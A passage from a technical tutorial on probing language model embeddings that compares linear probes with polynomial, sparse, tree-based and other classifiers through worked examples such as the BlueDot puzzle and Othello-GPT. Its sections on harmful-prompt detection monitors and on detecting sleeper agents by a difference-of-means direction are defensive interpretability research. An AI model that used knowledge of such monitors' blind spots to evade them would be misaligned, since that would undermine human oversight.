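Each uᵣ·z is a weighted sum like the one a linear probe computes, and each degree has its own 64 sums. Squaring one of these sums produces the products of all pairs of entries in z. The complete fifth-degree polynomial for Gemma has about 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

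Oldfield and colleagues trained the polynomial one degree at a time. They began with an ordinary linear probe, froze it, and fitted the second-degree term to improve the combined prediction. They then froze that term too and fitted the third. A user can stop after any degree and still have a working classifier, which is why they call it a truncated polynomial classifier. When they trained all the degrees together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

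This also lets the classifier save computation by evaluating the higher-degree terms only for prompts on which the linear probe is uncertain. On Gemma, this approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights in total than the linear probe.

#### How much the extra terms gained

The main experiments used WildGuardMix, a collection of 86,800 training prompts and 1,725 test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, many of them worded to evade detection. Oldfield and colleagues averaged each prompt's token vectors in the residual stream of four models, tried two layers per model, and kept the layer that did best on validation prompts. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). The last column is the gap, the polynomial's F1 minus the linear probe's.

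| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Degree-5 polynomial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The average gap is about 0.9 points. The polynomial did at least as well as a neural network with the same number of weights, so its simpler form did not hurt performance here. An even simpler probe, made only of squared weighted sums, beat the polynomial on Llama with 84.78 but did worse than the linear probe on Qwen.

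These gaps are small for a test of this size. With 1,725 prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Scoring both classifiers on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but much of a 0.83-point gap could still be due to chance. Oldfield and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, because every run was tested on the same ones.

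On Qwen, the gap was 1.85 points on the validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training data, but 0.04 on the test prompts. The extra terms evidently fit patterns in the training pool that didn't generalize.

At layer 40 of Gemma, the polynomial was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe overall, but almost 10 points more accurate on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest gains among many categories, so chance has probably inflated them. If a category has 100 test prompts, a ten-point gain is only ten prompts. Still, a linear probe used as a monitor may do badly on one kind of prompt even if its average accuracy looks adequate.

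The polynomial also did better on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a different definition of harm, where F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7. Precision and recall both improved, whereas changing the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

#### Can anyone read the products?

For a given prompt, dimensions i and j contribute exactly 2wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ to the score, since the pair appears twice in the sum. A small neural network's score can't be broken down this way. In an example from Oldfield and colleagues, the second-degree version scored a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb at 18.11, far into the harmful range. Pairs such as dimensions 4830 and 2483 made the largest contributions, about 0.005 each.

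That is less than 0.03% of the score. There are 14 million such pairs, so a list of the top ten explains almost nothing about the decision. We also don't know what dimension 4830 represents. Oldfield and colleagues call these numbers "neurons", although they are raw residual dimensions, and acknowledge that the combinations "lack obvious legibility to humans".

The 64 weighted sums are a better place to look. A reader can collect the texts with the most extreme values of uᵣ·z, as one would for a linear probe, and try to describe what they share. But the same second-degree term can have several equivalent forms. For example,

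x² + y² = ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)²

so a reader might study x and y, or x + y and x − y, and tell two different stories about one classifier. Taking the eigenvectors of the matrix of wᵢⱼ removes this freedom if the eigenvalues differ. A polynomial with just one weighted sum per degree would be much easier to read, but Oldfield and colleagues found that it didn't reliably beat the linear probe.

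A polynomial classifier should be easier to interpret if it uses SAE latents or allows only a few interactions. The product of two latents has a clear meaning because it is above zero only when both are active. With 16 latents there are 120 pairs, few enough to examine one by one. A polynomial of that size could show that two named features matter together. A later section returns to this idea with a quadratic probe that recovered a hidden feature. On raw dimensions, a polynomial is more useful as a detector and as a test for non-linear structure.

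### Sparse linear probes

For someone who mainly wants fewer coordinates to read, a non-linear classifier may be unnecessary. A k-sparse linear probe is an ordinary linear probe with at most k non-zero weights:

s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ

The written explanation is a list of k neurons and their weights. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, with k from 1 to 256. Finding the best k neurons among thousands is a hard search problem. For small k, they used a quick filter to remove neurons whose average activations barely differed between the classes, then used an algorithm to find a provably optimal set among the rest. For larger k, they repeatedly fitted a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

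A few neurons combined can detect a feature better than any one of them alone. Gurnee and colleagues detected the phrase "social security" by adding the activations of three neurons in an early layer. Each neuron also fired for many unrelated phrases, but the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

The scores for different k don't show why several neurons are necessary. If one neuron does badly and three do well, the model may be spreading a single feature over mixed neurons, as with "social security", or combining three clean neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A tree would detect this conjunction with three yes/no questions, and a linear probe can detect it by requiring the sum of three 0/1 values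 to exceed 2.5. The tree is no more accurate here, though some readers may prefer its format.

A single neuron's high score can also be misleading. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were so rare in the comparison data that they hardly affected the score. It is worth looking at everything that activates a neuron in a large and varied body of text before naming a split after it.

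Gurnee and colleagues tested some neurons by fixing them at zero. In the smallest Pythia model, doing this to one French neuron increased the model's loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, the same experiment increased the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can thus be a good detector and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

How readable the list is depends on the neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this by having a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict whether other texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average score over 100 neurons was between 0.57 and 0.67 in ordinary transformers and 0.87 in one designed to be sparse. In the ordinary models, even a three-neuron probe could be hard to describe. Tigges and colleagues got much better results in a larger model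 by looking only at extreme activations. A probe may therefore be easier to describe if its inputs record whether each neuron is above a high threshold.

A k-sparse probe is the natural baseline for any small tree. If a tree uses three neurons, a logistic regression on the same three neurons takes seconds to fit.

### Additive models, rule lists and prototypes

Three older kinds of classifier also suit small sets of coordinates. None of the experiments above tested them on layer embeddings, so the claims about them here are based only on their formulas.

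**Generalised additive models** replace each weight of a linear probe with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A generalized additive model can be explained with a set of plots, one for each coordinate. A linear probe is the special case where every plot is a straight line. Curves are useful when both very high and very low values of a neuron are evidence for a class, as can happen when its positive and negative activations represent different things. Boosted trees with one split each also form an additive model, with step-shaped curves.

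An additive model cannot represent XOR. If A and B are 0 or 1, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whatever curves the model uses. The first two scores therefore can't both be negative while the last two are both positive. Some versions add terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for chosen pairs of coordinates, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. Twenty coordinates have 190 pairs, so it helps to choose only a few.

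**Rule lists** are chains of "if" and "else if". A list for detecting dates with SAE latents might be:

- If the latent for dates is active, answer "date".
- Otherwise, if the latent for weekdays is active, answer "date".
- Otherwise, answer "not a date".

A decision list is a tree in which every split leads directly to at least one leaf. It suits a general rule with a few exceptions, such as those that feature absorption creates. Long lists are harder to follow than they look, because the tenth rule applies only when the nine before it do not.

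If every rule in the list tests a single yes/no coordinate, a linear probe on the same coordinates can reproduce the list. For three rules, the probe can use weights of size 4, 2 and 1 for the rules in order and a constant of size 0.5 for the default, each with a plus or minus sign for the answer it gives. Each number is larger than the sum of those after it, so the first rule that applies determines the answer. The list may be easier to read, but any gain in accuracy over a linear probe on the original values must come from the thresholds that turn those values into yes/no coordinates. Rules with two conditions can also express functions that a linear probe can't, such as XOR: "If A and B, negative; else if A, positive; else if B, positive; else negative."

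**Nearest-prototype classifiers** store a few example vectors with their labels and give each new vector the label of the closest one. The explanation is a comparison with another text, such as "this token's embedding is closest to that of 'bank' in a sentence about rivers". The reader doesn't have to interpret any coordinates, and rotating the axes doesn't change which example is closest because it preserves distances.

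With only one prototype per class, this is another linear probe. A vector h is closer to p₁ than to p₀ exactly when

2(p₁ − p₀)·h > ‖p₁‖² − ‖p₀‖²

If the prototypes are the class averages, the weights point along the difference between the averages, which is the direction MacDiarmid and colleagues used to detect sleeper agents. Several prototypes per class allow curved or broken boundaries, and four in total are enough for XOR. But a distance mixes all the dimensions, so a few rogue dimensions can determine which prototype is closest unless someone rescales them first. The comparison also doesn't show how the two texts are alike.

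| Classifier | What a reader examines | When to prefer it | Basis for this advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse oblique tree | A few short weighted sums and the branches between them | Different groups of examples need different linear rules | Experiments on image networks |
| Truncated polynomial | Weighted sums and their powers, or products of named latents | Accuracy matters most, or a small set of latents may interact | Experiments on four language models |
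| Sparse linear probe | A list of neurons with weights | A few neurons carry the property | Experiments on seven Pythia models |
| Additive model | One curve per coordinate | High and low values of a coordinate both count towards a class | Mathematics |
| Rule list | An ordered list of conditions | A general rule has a few exceptions | Mathematics |
| Nearest prototypes | Example texts | The coordinates have no clear meaning | Mathematics |

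## What non-linear classifiers find that linear probes miss

When a non-linear probe beats a linear probe on the same embeddings, quite different arrangements of the data can produce the same gap in performance. Five arrangements cover the main known cases, and a small decision tree looks different for each if it is given suitable coordinates.

| Arrangement | Example | What a small tree looks like |
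|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The property is present when a projection is close to zero | It splits twice on one coordinate, and the two outer leaves give the same answer |
| Exclusive-or (XOR) | Exactly one of two features is present | Both branches split on the same second coordinate, with opposite answers |
| Circle | The days of the week form a ring | Splits on two coordinates fence off part of the ring |
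| Separate clusters | Several unrelated groups of texts share a label | Several leaves give the same answer, but their paths test different coordinates |
| Context-dependent rule | "My stone" means black on one move and white on the next | The first split identifies the context, and each branch has its own rule |

All five can turn into the same deep, unreadable tree when the coordinates are unsuitable, so it is usually better to find the relevant directions first and then fit the tree.

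A linear probe's score narrows down what a non-linear classifier could be finding. If a well-fitted linear probe has an AUC close to 0.5 on plenty of data, the two classes have nearly the same average vector, as they do when one class surrounds the other. If the linear probe reaches 0.90 and a neural network 0.95, most of the evidence is linear, and the rest may come from a slight curve in the boundary between the classes or from a minority of texts that follow another rule.

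### The BlueDot puzzle

The clearest example of a large gap between linear probes and non-linear classifiers comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a competition by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot trained a small text classifier and deliberately made one of its features non-linear. A frozen sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network on top predicts eight yes/no features, such as whether the text is a question or mentions a food. Contestants had to find the non-linear feature in the second hidden layer, which represents each text as 64 neuron activations. That layer belongs to the added network, so the puzzle tests the diagnostic method but not a transformer's own layers.

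Pereverzev (2026), in *One axis and two features*, fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network for each feature. For seven features, both had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", which records whether the text mentions one, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. Pereverzev then tested a series of explanations, starting with the cheapest:

1. The label might be a Boolean combination of two other features. Pereverzev tried AND, OR and XOR on all 21 pairs of the other seven. The best of the 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.
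2. A plot of the principal components showed no dividing line, but the texts that mention a country lay closer to the middle.
3. The country texts might form one cluster. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average was right 49.5% of the time.
4. The classes might differ in vector length. Length had an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the order reversed, so the country texts tend to have shorter vectors.
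5. The boundary might be quadratic. A logistic regression on eight principal components, their squares and their products reached an AUC of 0.973. With two components it reached 0.86, and with about twelve, 0.99.

Pereverzev's conclusion that the country texts have no common centre doesn't follow from the third test. Comparing the distances to two averages is a linear rule, so it fails whenever the averages coincide, even if one class is a tight ball in the middle of the other.

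The quadratic probe also made it possible to find the direction that matters. The quadratic part of its score is xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. Measured along the matrix's eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, the products disappear and only squares remain:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Because it is negative, the score falls as a text moves away from zero in either direction along the corresponding eigenvector. This eigenvector alone gave an AUC of 0.944. Its cosine with the linear probe's direction for "food" was 0.87, and its cosine with every other feature's direction was at most 0.4. Pereverzev then used the squared projection on the food direction as the only input and predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

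So the same direction carries two features. The sign of a text's value along it indicates whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero indicates whether it mentions a country. The four combinations of the two labels were about equally common, so the result doesn't come from a correlation between the labels.

#### The same rule as a tree

Pereverzev didn't fit a decision tree, but we can derive one from this result. Let t be the projection on the food direction. The square t² is below c² exactly when t lies between −c and c, so any threshold on the squared projection is equivalent to a tree with three leaves:

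- Is t above −c? If not, the answer is "no country".
- If it is, is t above c? If so, the answer is "no country"; otherwise it is "country".

The tree makes the same decisions as the squared projection, but ties between the tree's scores would lower its AUC below 0.976. One more split at zero would divide the middle leaf into texts with and without food.

CART should find this tree if t is one of its input coordinates, as it found the band between −1 and 1 in the earlier worked example. The task is much harder on the 64 raw neurons, because t is a weighted sum of them.

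#### Other readings of the same layer

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, one of the winning entries, used a neural network that first compresses the 64 numbers to one or two learned dimensions. It predicted "country" with 94.7% accuracy from one dimension and 97.3% from two. In the two-dimensional version, texts that mention a country lie near the centre, and a text's direction from the centre predicts both food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy.

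The classifier itself uses this distance. Its answer for "country" flipped 99.2% of the time when the contestant moved country texts outwards without changing anything else, and 82.1% of the time when the other texts were moved inwards. The other seven answers changed at most 1.2% of the time. The three-leaf tree therefore approximates the classifier's rule well, but it replaces an ellipse with a strip and should lose two or three points of accuracy. A tree with four thresholds, two on each axis of the plane, could draw a box around the centre instead.

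*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* calls the arrangement an XOR with food. This is compatible with Pereverzev's first test, despite seeming to contradict it, because the country and food labels are unrelated but food changes which way a country moves the projection. A country moves the projection down towards zero in texts that mention food and up towards zero in other texts. Multiplying a projection by the sign for food cancels this reversal, and raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 43% to 93%. Since t times its own sign is |t|, "magnitude", "XOR" and "a rule that depends on food" can all describe the same data. The magnitude description gives the smallest tree because it needs only one coordinate.

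Pereverzev suggests that networks store features this way to save space. The puzzle is poor evidence for that, because the layer has 64 neurons for eight features and BlueDot set out to build a non-linear feature. The winning entry showed that a linear probe could still read "country" just before the layer's ReLU, mostly from 53 neurons that were negative for nearly every text. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so it erased this signal and left only the dartboard pattern.

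### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

The best-known gap between linear and non-linear probes on a transformer comes from the Othello model described earlier, and the choice of labels caused it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. They tried to read from its embeddings whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while small neural networks got as low as 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the model, both kinds of probe had error rates of 25% to 29%, so the neural-network probes weren't simply working out the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

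The linear probes were right 77% to 80% of the time, which is close to what a probe would get with no information about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, closed the gap between linear and non-linear probes by relabelling the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty". Their linear probe reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% that a neural network probe reached with the black and white labels. A stone is white when either it belongs to the player to move or black is to move, but not both. The old labels were therefore an XOR of these two conditions, so this case fits both the XOR row and the context row of the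 table.

The new labels also match how the model uses the information. Nanda and colleagues flipped a stone by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the embeddings, then checked whether the predicted legal moves matched the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated edits based on the non-linear probe and 2.72 with no edit.

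A more powerful probe may also be a poor substitute for the right labels when data are limited. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison with only about 4,700 positions per square. The non-linear probe on black and white reached 89% accuracy, and the linear probe on "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%. Some of that 89% is easy to get, because assuming that no disc has flipped since it was placed often gives the right answer. The non-linear probe achieved 45% of the possible improvement over this baseline, and the linear probe achieved 92%.

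### Circles and clusters

Circles are the best-documented curved arrangement in language models, but they seldom cause a gap. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE latents in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found groups that place the days of the week and the months around a circle in calendar order. To find the circle in other prompts, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to the points

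(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), with α running from 0 to 6 for the seven days

Engels and colleagues then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced only the circle's two coordinates at the word "Monday", setting everything else in the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They call such a feature multi-dimensional, though it is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

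One straight line can separate any single point on a circle, or any run of neighbours, from the rest, so a linear probe can detect "Monday" or "weekend". It fails within the plane on a label such as "Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday", because those days alternate with the others. A tree also handles single days easily. If Monday is at (1, 0), it is the only day with a first coordinate above 0.8, so one split isolates it. Tuesday takes two splits. Requiring a first coordinate above 0.2 leaves Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and then requiring a second coordinate above 0.4 leaves only Tuesday.

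The ring of weekday vectors may be seven separate clusters. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for anything a model might store between two days. One candidate was the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

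For prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, so these prompts didn't fill the spaces between days either.

Seven clusters suit a tree better than a continuous ring does, because a threshold between two clusters separates few similar examples. But the surrounding text shifts all seven clusters together. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. A tree with fixed thresholds on the two ring coordinates would often confuse neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the shift, and subtracting it reduced the scatter to 0.23. A linear probe on the full embedding may be able to do this subtraction if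 other dimensions carry the shift, but a small tree restricted to the ring coordinates can't.

A circle in a plot is also weak evidence about how a model calculates. GPT-2 has the circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems that Engels and colleagues gave it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and others, which found that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the computation. They also cite studies that trace such shapes to regularities in the training text.

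Linear probes can distinguish separate clusters more often than a two-dimensional plot suggests. To give each of n cluster centres a chosen score, a probe on a d-dimensional embedding must satisfy n equations using d weights and a constant. If n is at most d + 1 and the centres don't all lie in a flat space of fewer than n − 1 dimensions, a solution exists for every labelling. Seven clusters need only six dimensions, so a linear probe might read "Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday" from the full embedding even though no line in the ring's plane separates those days from the others. This is less reliable when clusters are wide or overlap.

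### XORs that a linear probe can read

The same reasoning helps explain a surprising result about XOR. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with statements about where cities are. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". The model has no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present, but a linear probe on the final token's embedding could predict this almost perfectly.

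The baseline here is 75%, because a linear probe can represent OR, which gives the same answer as XOR in three of the four combinations. After the author shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect each word, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%. Random non-linear processing alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

One reply proposes interference. The model may represent A slightly differently when B is also present, perhaps because the two compete for the same attention heads. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, we can write the embedding as

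h = a·u + b·v + ab·e

where u and v are the directions of the two features and e is a small side effect of having both. Without e, the four combinations form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can read XOR. If e points even slightly out of that plane, the four points are in general position. A linear probe can then recover ab, the one term that it lacked for XOR. If e is very short, the probe needs very large weights, which also amplify any noise.

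Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute AND for every pair of 100 inputs. The networks learned to mix all the inputs in every neuron in a way that lets a linear readout recover any truth table for a pair. Using Newgas's example values, with one neuron of each of the four kinds and no constant, we calculate that the weight vector for XOR has to be 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to use a single input rather than XOR if both fit the labels equally well.

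The result doesn't hold for every model. In another reply, a commenter describes an attempt with the same names and the sentiment of product reviews, in which the XOR probe reached only 75%. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, someone beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Where the effect does occur, it removes the gap between linear probes and non-linear classifiers, so a researcher who sees no gap may overlook the interaction. It also makes balanced XOR tractable for greedy trees such as CART, which otherwise fail on it. Adding the linear XOR probe's score as a coordinate lets CART use it in a single split, but the split is interpretable only if someone has worked out that the score represents an XOR.

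### Does the architecture rule out large gaps?

Saurez and colleagues argue that a transformer's linear steps force it to store features in fixed directions. They also found that these directions are stable across different wordings. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a name such as "France" with the vectors for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four sets of concepts, a name's vector was more similar to descriptions of the same concept than to descriptions of others in 86% to 98% of attention heads.

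Othello-GPT fits the argument well, since it stopped looking like an exception once researchers used better labels. Circular representations are also compatible with the argument, because the theorem guarantees only a fixed subspace, which may have two or more dimensions. The claim that this subspace shrinks to a single direction depends on a separate argument about training.

Magnitude is harder to rule out, because a feed-forward block isn't a linear step. With ReLU neurons, two are enough to turn a distance from zero into an ordinary linear feature:

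|t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t)

The BlueDot classifier does something similar in two dimensions. According to the winning entry, the layer after the dartboard contains neurons that each activate when a text lies far enough out in a different direction, and the sum of their activations approximates the distance from the centre. This lets a linear classifier recover "country". *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* reports that a linear classifier's accuracy on "country" was 99% in the first hidden layer, 43% in the second and 96% in the third. Feed-forward blocks in a transformer could decode a feature in the same way.

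The argument therefore implies that a model linearly stores anything it copies between tokens or converts directly into a prediction. The argument doesn't cover information that only a later feed-forward block uses. If large gaps exist in language models, they are more likely in the early and middle layers than just before the output.

The evidence so far suggests that the gaps between non-linear classifiers and linear probes are usually small. The two large gaps that no relabelling has removed involve the country feature and the modular-division model that Saurez and colleagues trained with a non-linear output stage. In both cases, someone designed the network to permit or produce such a feature. For harmful prompts in ordinary language models, polynomial classifiers beat linear probes by only about one point. If a gap of 0.5 appears in an ordinary language model, the labels are the first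 thing to check.

### How to diagnose a gap

Each of these steps takes more work or is harder to interpret than the one before, so it makes sense to stop at the first one that explains the gap.

1. **Relabel.** Divide the texts by a context that might matter, such as who is speaking or whose turn it is, and fit a linear probe within each part. If the separate probes work and their weights point in roughly opposite directions, define the label relative to the context and fit one probe to everything. If the gap disappears, a tree needs only the context and the new label to reproduce the old one.

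2. **Check vector length.** Use length as the only input, measured both from zero and from the average embedding. An AUC well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it. A partial success, like the 0.79 in the puzzle, suggests that distance matters in some directions but not in others.

3. **Try Boolean combinations of known labels.** Twenty labels have 190 pairs, which makes 570 tests of AND, OR and XOR, so some will match by luck and the best one needs confirming on new texts. A failure here rules out only a relationship between the labels. The country feature failed all 63 tests and still had an XOR in its geometry.

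4. **Fit a quadratic.** Start with eight to twelve principal components, subtract their averages and look at the eigenvalues. One dominant eigenvalue suggests a magnitude on one axis. Two of similar size with the same sign suggest a distance from the centre of a plane, and two with opposite signs suggest XOR or a rule that reverses with context. The sizes depend on how the components are scaled, so check each axis by using it alone, as Pereverzev did. If a neural network still does much better than the quadratic, look for separate clusters among the positive examples, or add more components in case the relevant direction has little variance.

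5. **Fit a small tree on the directions found.** First compare each direction with the linear probes for known features, because a split on "food" is much easier to understand than a split on an unnamed eigenvector. Then limit the tree to about five leaves and compare it with the quadratic probe. For XOR, the quadratic's own axes are a better choice than the two features. If A and B are 0 or 1, one of the axes is A − B, which is zero exactly when the two agree. Thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 on that axis give a tree with three leaves, and CART can find it one split at a time.

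## Checking that the result describes the model and not the classifier

A hypothetical network takes a picture of an addition such as "3 + 4", recognises the two digits, adds them and draws the answer. To find out where it does the adding, a researcher probes each layer for whether the answer is odd, which is true when exactly one digit is odd. If an early layer stores "first digit odd" and "second digit odd" along separate directions but the network hasn't added anything yet, a linear probe fails there. It succeeds only at later layers, once the network has worked out the answer. A decision tree with those two facts as coordinates is right every time at the early layer, because the tree does the last step of the calculation itself. A large enough neural network used as the probe could even get the answer from the pixels.

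The tree's rules still show that the layer holds both facts, but they don't show that it holds the answer.

### Control tasks

A classifier can also score well by memorising. If the task is to label parts of speech, a probe can identify the word "table" from its embedding and label it a noun because "table" was a noun in the training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much probes can memorise in this way. Each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones in their usual proportions, and kept it at every occurrence, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

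Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its tiny lead on the real tags is poor evidence of non-linear structure. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the neural network beat the simplest probe by 92.3% to 89.0%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning that it learned the random rule slightly better than the real one. Hewitt and Liang accept that a neural network may be the right choice for such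 a task if it is tuned for selectivity. Fewer hidden units and stronger penalties on the weights could improve selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain these probes, didn't reliably do so.

### How much a tree can memorise

Hewitt and Liang didn't test trees, but the number of leaves limits how much a tree can memorise. Suppose 5,000 equally common words have random yes/no labels, and a tree sorts them into equal-sized leaves without regard to the labels. A leaf with m words gives all of them the majority label, which is right for about 1/2 + 0.4/√m of them.

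| Leaves | Words per leaf | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 625 | 52% |
| 500 | 10 | 62% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 100% |

CART would do better than this because it searches many splits and keeps ones that fit the labels by chance. On a control task, these splits also help on the test texts, because those texts contain mostly the same words with the same labels.

A linear probe can memorise more than its simple form suggests. By the earlier argument about separate clusters, one with 768 coordinates can usually match any yes/no labelling of 769 vectors. An eight-leaf tree can guarantee a perfect match for only eight. So a small tree should usually memorise less than a linear probe on the full embedding, while an ensemble can memorise far more than a small tree. These invented figures show a typical pattern for a yes/no task:

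| Probe (invented figures) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| 300 boosted trees | 93% | 88% | 5 |
| One tree with eight leaves | 84% | 53% | 31 |

The ensemble is the most accurate and the least selective. Its three extra points could come from real non-linear structure or from memorised words. One way to find out is to test all three probes on words that never occur in the training texts. If the ensemble keeps its lead there, memorised words can't explain it.

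However, high selectivity doesn't rule out the problem with the digits. The tree that computes whether a sum is odd needs only four leaves, so it would do badly on random labels and have high selectivity, even though it does the addition itself.

A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes probes that predict which states from a chain of reasoning let a model recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the second control, selectivity measured in AUC averaged about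 0.28 on the Llama model and 0.26 on the Qwen model, so the probes detected more than position.

Selectivity is hard to interpret as an absolute number. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which follows probes through the training of two Pythia models, selectivity for two grammatical properties rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. For some other tasks, it was higher than the real probe's score. This can happen when the score is R², which is negative if a probe predicts worse than always guessing the mean.

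A high control score isn't always caused by the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The embeddings also affect the score, because they make some words easier to identify than others. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier can identify the input token most easily in the earliest layers, so a control task based on words is easiest there. Comparing a tree with a linear probe on the same layer avoids this complication.

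### The case for the most accurate probe

Some researchers think that penalising a probe for being powerful is a mistake. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property T and an embedding R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the embedding. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it, except through sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information the embedding carries about the property, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest limit. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an embedding that encodes it.

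Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument holds for the quantity they define, but that quantity can't be used to answer most questions about layers. They prove that a sentence's BERT embeddings contain exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does, provided that no two embeddings are identical. In practice, their best probes extracted about 3.38 bits about English parts of speech from BERT and 3.22 from fastText, which gives a word one vector regardless of context. BERT yielded more than fastText in only five of eleven languages. They conclude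 that research should concentrate on how easy information is to extract, but leave open how to measure that.

### Counting the cost of the classifier in bits

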